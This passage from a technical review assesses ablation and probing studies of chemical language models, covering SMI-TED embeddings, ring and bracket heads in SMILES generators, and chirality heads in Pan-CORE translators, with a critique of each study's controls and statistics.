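Experimenters can also ablate a direction in the model's activity that seems to encode a property, rather than a head. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chemical Language Models*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports such interventions on MoLFormer and SMI-TED, an encoder–decoder that reads a SMILES string and writes it back. The researchers used linear probes to find directions for chemical properties, and found cleaner ones in SMI-TED. After intervening on these directions, they concluded that both models use them, SMI-TED at an earlier stage than MoLFormer. They also found that attention matched molecular geometry only weakly, whereas Ross and colleagues had reported high similarity scores for MoLFormer.

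The abstract does not name the properties or layers, specify the intervention or which output changed, or give effect sizes or controls. If the measured output was the model's choice of tokens, the result concerns SMILES and not property prediction.

A common form of this intervention removes the part of the activity *x* that varies along a probe's direction *w*, a vector of length one, and leaves the average μ in place:

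$$x' = x - \big((x-\mu)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

If the output first changes when the experimenter does this in layer 3 of one model and layer 8 of another, the first model may use the property earlier, or the probe may have found the direction more accurately in that model's early layers. Let *c* be the cosine between the probe direction *w* and the direction the model uses. The intervention removes a share *c*² of the signal along the true direction, which is 81% for a cosine of 0.9 but only 25% for a cosine of 0.5. Two models could therefore use a property equally early, and the one with cleaner probe directions would still show the larger effect. SMI-TED had the cleaner directions, so probe accuracy needs to be ruled out as the explanation.

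The comparison also needs a control with changes of the same size along random directions, because the two models may amplify an early disturbance differently.

The directions also need a control for composition, meaning how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) warns that composition can account for much of a probe's success. Flexible probes made from decision trees recovered composition even after the researchers had tried to remove it from the activity. A direction labelled "solubility" could encode the number of carbons, or the length of the string, given the length effects that Elabid and colleagues measured. In early MoLFormer layers, it could overlap with the position features that Kenneth and colleagues found. The model might well use such a direction, so a successful intervention would not show that the label is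 right.

### Ablating SMI-TED's molecule embedding

SMI-TED has 12 encoder layers and combines the vectors of all tokens into a single embedding of 768 numbers. Its decoder generates the SMILES string from that embedding, and a separate readout can predict properties from the same embedding. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated parts of the embedding and examined the decoded string.

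They tested the 768 coordinates, which they call neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which at most 80 can be active for a given molecule, and it explains about 97% of the variance in the embedding. The test molecules came from a set of 10,000 drug-like compounds.

| | Coordinates | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number ablated | 768 | 2,501 |
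| Replacement value | The coordinate's mean | Zero |
| Test molecules for each | 100 with extreme values | Up to 100 in which the feature was active |
| Number that produced a valid but different molecule | 0 | 749 |

Only 14 of the 768 coordinates produced any invalid string when ablated. Ablating features had far more specific effects. Zeroing a feature that responds to carbonyl groups replaced a carbonyl with a pentyl chain and kept the core of the molecule. Zeroing another turned an amine into a methyl group. Cohen and colleagues conclude that chemical information is spread over many coordinates, while single features often represent particular chemical concepts.

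The comparison would be stronger if the changes were the same size. A feature is a direction across all 768 coordinates, so zeroing it may move the embedding further than resetting one coordinate does. Moving the embedding the same distance in random directions would show how often a shift of that size produces a different molecule. If the decoded vector was the autoencoder's reconstruction, reconstruction error could also have altered some of the strings. Decoding the reconstruction with no features zeroed would show how many.

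Even a perfectly controlled version would test reconstruction and not property prediction. The decoder chooses one token at a time, so a small change in the embedding has no visible effect unless it changes which token wins. A property readout returns a continuous number and can respond to any change. For a linear readout with weight *w*<sub>j</sub> on coordinate *j*, the change in prediction is

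$$d = w_j\,(\mu_j - z_j)$$

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the coordinate's original value and μ<sub>j</sub> its mean. With a weight of 0.4 and a change of 1.5, the predicted log solubility would move by 0.6 while the decoded string stayed the same. In the other direction, zeroing the carbonyl feature could change the decoded molecule without changing a predicted solubility at all, if the readout gives that direction no weight.

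Cohen and colleagues reported changes in molecular descriptors after zeroing three features. They decoded the altered embedding and calculated the descriptors by running chemistry software on the resulting structure, so the values describe the new molecule and are not SMI-TED's predictions about the original one.

Their closest approach to property prediction was a classifier for mitochondrial toxicity, trained on 3,742 compounds, 529 of them toxic. Logistic regression performed almost equally well on the 768 coordinates and on the 6,144 features, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.603 and 0.606. They found statistically significant coefficients for 213 coordinates but only 19 features, and inferred that the autoencoder concentrates the toxicity signal in a few features.

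The count of 19 does not support that inference. If no feature were related to toxicity, about 5% of valid tests, or roughly 300 of 6,144, should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A much smaller number suggests that the *p*-values are unreliable, which is expected when there are more features than compounds. The reported score of 0.606 also comes from a classifier that was given every feature. Replacing the 19 features with their means and measuring the drop in accuracy on held-out compounds would have tested whether they are necessary. Keeping those 19 and ablating the rest would have tested whether they are sufficient.

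## What ablation has shown about SMILES grammar and chirality

Other ablation studies in chemistry test models that write molecules as strings. A generator produces a SMILES string one token at a time, while a translator reads one string for a molecule and writes a different string for the same molecule. A program can check exactly whether the output is correct, so these experiments avoid some of the difficulties of the property studies.

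### Outputs that a program can check

A SMILES string is valid if its parentheses balance, its ring digits come in pairs and no atom has more bonds than its valence allows. Deleting the last character of acetaminophen's string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, leaves a ring that never closes, and chemistry software rejects it. Checking validity requires no laboratory measurements, so the result has no measurement noise. The experimenter can also generate as many strings as needed, whereas the ESOL test set has only 113 compounds. With 10,000 strings, a validity of 80% has a 95% margin of error of ±0.8 percentage points.

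The ablation effect is then the rise in the share of invalid strings. One mistake spoils a whole string, so small weaknesses add up. If a model has to close *m* rings and gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{valid}) = q^{m}$$

With three rings, a *q* of 0.97 gives a validity of 91%, and a *q* of 0.63 gives 25%.

Validity also doesn't measure every kind of damage. A generator that stopped writing rings after ablation would make no ring errors, and a string without rings, such as `CCCC`, can still be valid. The intact and ablated models each generate their own strings, so the experimenter can't compare them molecule by molecule.

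Chirality is a stricter test. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, which SMILES distinguishes with the marks `@` and `@@`. Seen from the atom written just before the chiral centre, the centre's other neighbours are listed anticlockwise for `@` and clockwise for `@@`. Both `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` are therefore the same form of the amino acid alanine. The second string starts from the nitrogen, which changes the order of the neighbours and therefore the mark, so a translator can't simply copy the mark from one string to the other.

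None of these scores measures property prediction. A property predictor never writes a string, so a head that a generator needs to close rings could be unused in a predictor. The difference is greater for chirality, because the two mirror-image forms of a compound dissolve equally well in water, and a model could therefore predict solubility perfectly while ignoring chiral marks.

### Ring and branch heads in a generator

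In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Kristof Varadi, Mark Marosi and Peter Antal studied a 25-million-parameter generator that they had trained on about 244 million drug-like molecules. The model has six layers with eight attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L2H7 is the eighth head in the third layer. Nearly all the strings the intact model generates are valid.

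They looked for heads that link a closing token to its opener, such as the second `1` of a ring to the first. A head's "pointer mass" is the average attention weight that it gives to the right opener:

$$\text{pointer mass}(h) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

*E* contains every pair of a closing token *i* and its opener *j*. They also ablated heads and measured two outcomes. The first, "event specificity", is the drop in the correct token's score margin at ring or branch events, relative to the drop at control tokens. The second is the validity of 10,000 newly generated strings.

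| Head | Apparent role | Pointer mass | Event specificity | Valid strings after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H7 | Rings | 0.307 | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| L1H2 | Rings | 0.033 | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| L2H3 | Branches | 0.490 | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Ten random heads, one at a time | None | – | – | 90.3% (average) |

The head that attends most to ring openings, L2H7, is much less important than L1H2, which barely attends to them. Someone choosing a single ring head from the attention map would have picked L2H7. If event specificity is a plain difference in scores, ablating L1H2 reduces the odds of the correct token against its nearest rival by a factor of about 145, while ablating L2H7 reduces them by a factor of 1.7.

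Varadi and colleagues call L2H7 a pointer and L1H2 a writer. L1H2 can't use L2H7's output when the model chooses a token, because layer 1 runs before layer 2, although the names suggest that L2H7 finds the opener and L1H2 acts on it. The researchers acknowledge this constraint and conclude that the two heads have separate functions. L2H7 could still depend on L1H2, and recording L2H7's attention after ablating L1H2 would show whether it does.

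Ablating L2H3 reduced validity more than ablating L2H7, although the two heads had almost the same event specificity. One possible reason is that the strings contain more branches than rings, which would give the model more chances to make an error. Validity alone can't show whether this is right, because the published result doesn't separate unclosed rings, unbalanced parentheses and impossible valences. It is also unclear what replaced the heads' activity. If it was set to zero, part of L1H2's effect could come from losing the constant part of its output.

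### What ten random heads can show

Ablating a random head left 90.3% of strings valid on average, so even these controls did some harm. Ablating L2H7 lowered validity by 20 percentage points, only about 11 points more than a typical control.

How unusual that is depends on the spread of the ten controls, but the paper gives only their average. L2H7 would stand out if every control had left about 90% of strings valid, but the average would be the same if nine controls had done no harm and one had left only 3% valid. If the intact validity is 100%, ablating the ten controls lowered validity by 97 points in total. At most four of them could have lowered it as much as L2H7 did (20.4 points), two as much as L2H3 (36.3) and one as much as L1H2 (74.6). The evidence is therefore strong for L1H2 and weak for L2H7, although with only ten controls even L1H2 can't have a rank *p*-value below 1/11.

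Varadi and colleagues don't say why they left layer 0 out of the random draw. They may have done so because every later layer builds on these heads, so ablating them might ruin the strings in ways unrelated to ring digits. But if ablating any one of several heads in layer 0 does as much damage as ablating L1H2, then L1H2 is less exceptional in the network as a whole than it appears in the table.

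Even without layer 0, the controls also differ in depth from the tested heads, which are all in layers 1 and 2. Layers 3 to 5 contain 24 of the 40 eligible heads, so about six of the ten controls probably came from there. If late heads matter less for grammar, the control average of 90.3% is too lenient a standard. The better comparison for L1H2 is with the other seven heads in layer 1. The researchers had already ablated all 48 heads to map event specificity, so measuring validity for all of them would have required generating only 480,000 strings.

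In the same study, Varadi and colleagues extracted representations from the intact generator and trained a separate predictor on them for several drug-related properties, including solubility. With sparse-autoencoder features, the predicted and measured solubilities had a correlation of 0.513 on held-out scaffolds. Ablating L1H2, extracting the representations again and measuring the change in that correlation would show whether the ring head matters for predicting solubility as well as for SMILES grammar.

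They also tested valence, a rule that depends more on chemistry. A linear probe on layer 3 predicted with 99.1% accuracy how many more bonds an atom could form. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream made double and triple bonds more likely, as expected, but no bond's score changed by more than 0.05, which alters the odds by about 5%. The effect may have been small because the added vector was small compared with the residual stream. Since the experiment never removed the direction, it doesn't show whether the model needs it to keep valences legal.

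### One bracket head in a looped model

Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, sorted invalid strings by type of error, so their ablations show which rule a head affects. Their generators are tiny, with 53,000 and 206,000 parameters. Each has a single transformer block with four attention heads, and runs this block eight times in a row before it chooses a token. If *f* is the block and *x*<sub>0</sub> the tokens' starting vectors, the final state is

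$$x_8 = f(f(f(f(f(f(f(f(x_0)))))))) = f^{8}(x_0)$$

A head has the same weights in each of the eight runs, or passes, but its activity differs, so an experimenter can ablate it in one pass and leave it running in the other seven.

The simplest ablation is to stop early and read the output after fewer passes, which removes all the later ones. Jindal and Ju did this with the larger model, and also trained separate models that had fewer passes from the start:

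| Passes | Valid strings, model trained with that many passes | Valid strings, eight-pass model stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 98.4% |

Two passes are enough for a model that learned to work with two, but a model trained with eight depends on most of them. In the eight-pass model, bracket errors fell below 5% after pass 3, ring errors after pass 5 and valence errors after pass 6. (By "brackets" the paper means the parentheses around branches.)

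They then zeroed each of the four heads in each of the eight passes, 32 ablations in all, and generated 2,000 strings for each. One head stood out. The changes below are in percentage points and average over three training runs:

| Ablation | Bracket errors, larger model | Validity, larger model | Bracket errors, smaller model | Validity, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket head, pass 1 | +23 | −23 | +10 | −10 |
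| Bracket head, pass 2 | +17 | −17 | +5 | −6 |
| Bracket head, pass 3 | +5 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Bracket head, any later pass | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 |
| Any other head, any pass | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 |

This comparison is more thorough than one with ten random heads because it covers every head in every pass. In the larger model, ring and valence errors stayed at their normal level, so the damage seems confined to brackets. But each invalid string counts under only one type of error, so a string with both bracket and ring errors might appear only under brackets. Still, about three quarters of the strings passed every check, and many of those would have failed if the ablation had broken ring matching in general.

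### Removing the head and removing the whole pass

As a control, Jindal and Ju ablated all of pass 1 in the larger model. Bracket errors stayed at their normal level, and validity fell by only 0.5 points, which is within the sampling error for 2,000 strings. Removing one head therefore did about 46 times as much damage as removing the entire pass that contains it.

To interpret this, one has to know exactly what each ablation removed. Zeroing the bracket head in pass 1 takes away one output, once. The other three heads and the feed-forward part still run in that pass, and the bracket head itself runs as usual from pass 2 onward. "All of pass 1" could mean either of two things, and the paper doesn't specify which:

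| What the ablation removes | What pass 1 still adds | Change in validity |
|---|---|---|
| The bracket head | The other three heads and the feed-forward part | −23 |
| All four heads (one meaning of "all of pass 1") | The feed-forward part | −0.5 |
| The whole block (the other meaning) | Nothing | −0.5 |

Jindal and Ju read the control as evidence that the damage comes from losing this particular head. If the model were fragile in its first pass, removing all of that pass should also have caused harm, but it did not. They conclude that bracket matching depends on the head. Their second control supports the first of these claims. In all three training runs, the bracket head had the smallest activity of the four heads in pass 1, and ablating the head with the largest activity did no greater damage, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

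But the same control is evidence against necessity, because under either meaning the model loses everything that the bracket head does in pass 1 and still matches brackets normally. Losing the head's contribution therefore can't by itself explain the 23-point drop. Most of the drop must come from the state that the rest of pass 1 produces when the head is missing, which later passes process incorrectly and don't correct. This resembles the insertion of false information that Li and Janson call spoofing.

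For example, suppose that at a closing parenthesis the other three heads together write +1 in some direction of the residual stream and the bracket head writes −1. Later passes receive 0 and continue correctly. If only the bracket head is zeroed, they receive +1 and continue as if the branch were still open. If all four heads are zeroed, they receive 0 again. The bracket head is therefore necessary only when the other heads are active, which is an interaction between components.

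If "all of pass 1" means the whole block, the control is less informative than it looks. Skipping the first of eight identical steps leaves seven:

$$f^{7}(x_0)$$

Stopping after pass 7 gives exactly the same result, provided that the block receives no signal indicating which pass it is in, and the paper describes none. Validity after pass 7 was 98.7%, slightly above the 98.4% after pass 8. The harmless control would then be further evidence that the model can do without any one pass, not that pass 1 in particular is robust to damage.

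The head's effect in pass 1 is therefore real and specific to brackets, but its activity in that pass is necessary only when the rest of the pass runs. Two further ablations would clarify the head's role. The first would zero it in all eight passes at once, because zeroing it in pass 1 alone leaves seven more chances to match the brackets. The second would zero each of the 15 combinations of the four heads in pass 1, using 30,000 strings in total, to show which of the other heads cause the damage when the bracket head is missing.

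### Training runs and model sizes

The bracket head's number varies between training runs. It is head 1, 2 and 0 in the larger model's three runs, and head 3, 1 and 3 in the smaller model's. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so the runs should be compared by whether one head stands out in each.

In the larger model, a single head has a large effect on bracket matching. Jindal and Ju conclude that the smaller model spreads bracket matching over several heads, but they generalize from the run with the weakest effect, in which ablating any one head raised bracket errors by at most 3 points. The largest increase from ablating a single head averages 10 points over the three runs, so it must average about 13.5 in the other two, and a single head must have a large effect in at least one of them. These results are consistent with the smaller model concentrating bracket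 matching in one head in some runs but not in others.

Even in that run, the small effects don't prove that the computation is spread across the heads, because later passes could have compensated for the ablation or two heads could be redundant with each other.

Both generators rely on one head more than any other for branches, although one has over 100 times as many parameters as the other. Little else can be compared, because Varadi's group removed a head that runs once per token, whereas the 23-point effect comes from removing one of a head's eight runs.

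### Three heads for chirality

In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026) studied translators called Pan-CORE. An encoder reads a randomly ordered SMILES string and compresses it into one vector of 512 numbers, and a decoder writes the canonical string from that vector. A translation counts as correct only if every token matches. The encoder and decoder have eight layers of eight heads each, numbered from zero.

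During training, accuracy on chiral marks stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 for more than 30,000 steps, no better than guessing between `@` and `@@`, and then rose abruptly. To locate the change, Li and colleagues swapped encoders and decoders from before and after the jump and tested the combinations on molecules with chiral marks from ZINC20, a database of purchasable compounds. The old pair translated 45% correctly and the new pair 92%. The new encoder with the old decoder reached 67%, but the old encoder with the new decoder reached only 49%, so replacing the encoder alone helped much more than replacing the decoder alone. On PubChem, a more varied collection, the new encoder alone helped much less (50%, compared with 43% for the old pair and 76% for the new).

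They next found three encoder heads whose attention to chiral marks increased most during the jump: heads 1 and 7 in layer 6 and head 5 in layer 7. They masked the outputs of these heads, one at a time and together, in the fully trained model. As a control, they masked three random heads from the same layers.

In the paper's results table, accuracy on chiral molecules fell from 0.9993 to 0.7571 for ZINC20 and from 0.9837 to 0.7826 for PubChem. The paper's text instead gives falls from 0.9997 to 0.8155 for ZINC20 and from 0.9975 to 0.7826 for PubChem. In the table, 0.8155 is the accuracy on all ZINC20 molecules, chiral or not, so the true effect on chiral ZINC20 molecules is larger than the text states.

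Converting the table's accuracies into numbers of wrong translations makes the pattern easier to see. Each test set has 2,000 molecules, with strings of up to 100 tokens:

| Heads ablated | ZINC20, 1,519 chiral | ZINC20, 481 others | PubChem, 368 chiral | PubChem, 1,632 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Layer 6, head 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Layer 6, head 7 | 19 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
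| Layer 7, head 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| All three | 369 | 0 | 80 | 29 |
| Three random heads | 2 | 0 | 11 | 24 |

On ZINC20, all 369 errors are in chiral molecules, and in 364 of them the translation is correct apart from the chiral marks. On PubChem, ablating the three chiral heads causes about as many errors in molecules without chiral marks as ablating the three random heads (29 and 24), but many more in chiral molecules (80 and 11). This difference between the two kinds of molecule under the same ablation is good evidence that the chiral heads are selective.

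Testing the heads only one at a time would have missed most of the effect, because they evidently compensate for one another. On chiral ZINC20 molecules, ablating the three heads separately adds 4, 18 and 0 errors, a total of 22, but ablating them together adds 368. On PubChem, the separate ablations add 12 errors in total and the joint ablation adds 74.

Ablating the same three heads just before the jump, when the model could not yet tell mirror images apart, made almost no difference on ZINC20 (0.447 versus 0.455 for the intact model). The heads therefore became important for chirality as the model learned to handle it. Without them, the trained model still translates 76% of chiral ZINC20 molecules correctly, far more than before the jump, so other components must carry some of the information.

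It is not known exactly what the three heads contribute. They might work out the order of the neighbours around the chiral centre, or only pass the chiral mark along to other positions. Li and colleagues claim only that the model has learned to resolve chiral marks in SMILES. It could do this without applying the rules of stereochemistry as a chemist would.

### One control out of 105

The control consisted of a single random set of three heads, although a complete comparison was possible. Layer 6 has six heads besides the two chiral ones, and layer 7 has seven besides the one. The number of control sets with two heads from layer 6 and one from layer 7 is

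$$\binom{6}{2} \times 7 = 15 \times 7 = 105$$

Testing all 105 controls on both sets of 2,000 molecules would take 420,000 translations. Li and colleagues ran about 450,000 for their reported results, which cover five ablations at three stages of training in three models, on five test sets. If ablating the chiral heads did more damage than ablating any of the controls, the rank *p*-value would be 1/106, or about 0.009, whereas the lowest possible value with one control is 0.5.

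For ZINC20 this hardly matters, because it would be surprising if many of the other sets also caused hundreds of errors and all of them in chiral molecules. For long strings, the missing controls are a real problem. The table gives the share of all PubChem molecules that the trained model translated correctly:

| Tokens in the string | Intact | Three chiral heads ablated | Three random heads ablated |
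|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.983 |
| 101–200 | 0.963 | 0.509 | 0.737 |
| 201–300 | 0.912 | 0.178 | 0.424 |
| 301–400 | 0.801 | 0.053 | 0.205 |

Ablating the random heads does almost no harm on short strings but causes errors in most translations of more than 200 tokens. Long strings are more likely to fail because a translation must match exactly to count as correct. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.205 on 350-token strings would mean that only about one token in 220 was wrong.

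Ablating the chiral heads does still more damage on long strings, but the damage is no longer confined to chirality. In strings of 101 to 200 tokens, the model mistranslates 35% of molecules without chiral marks when these heads are ablated, compared with 25% when random heads are ablated. Only 42% of the wrong translations of chiral molecules would be correct without the marks, compared with 99% on ZINC20. The chiral heads evidently have other functions in long strings, as the random heads do. The other 104 control sets could show whether the extra damage is unusual for three heads in these layers. Li and colleagues limit their claim of selectivity to short strings that the model translates with high confidence.

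The size of the effect also depends on the model. The results above come from the Pan-CORE model with the best accuracy on new molecules, which has 56 million parameters. Ablating its three chiral heads lowered accuracy on chiral ZINC20 molecules by 24 points. In the largest Pan-CORE model, which has 83 million parameters, ablating that model's own three chiral heads lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The larger model may spread the task over more heads, or the three heads chosen for their rise in attention may have been the wrong ones. Ablating larger groups of heads in its last two encoder layers would help distinguish these explanations.
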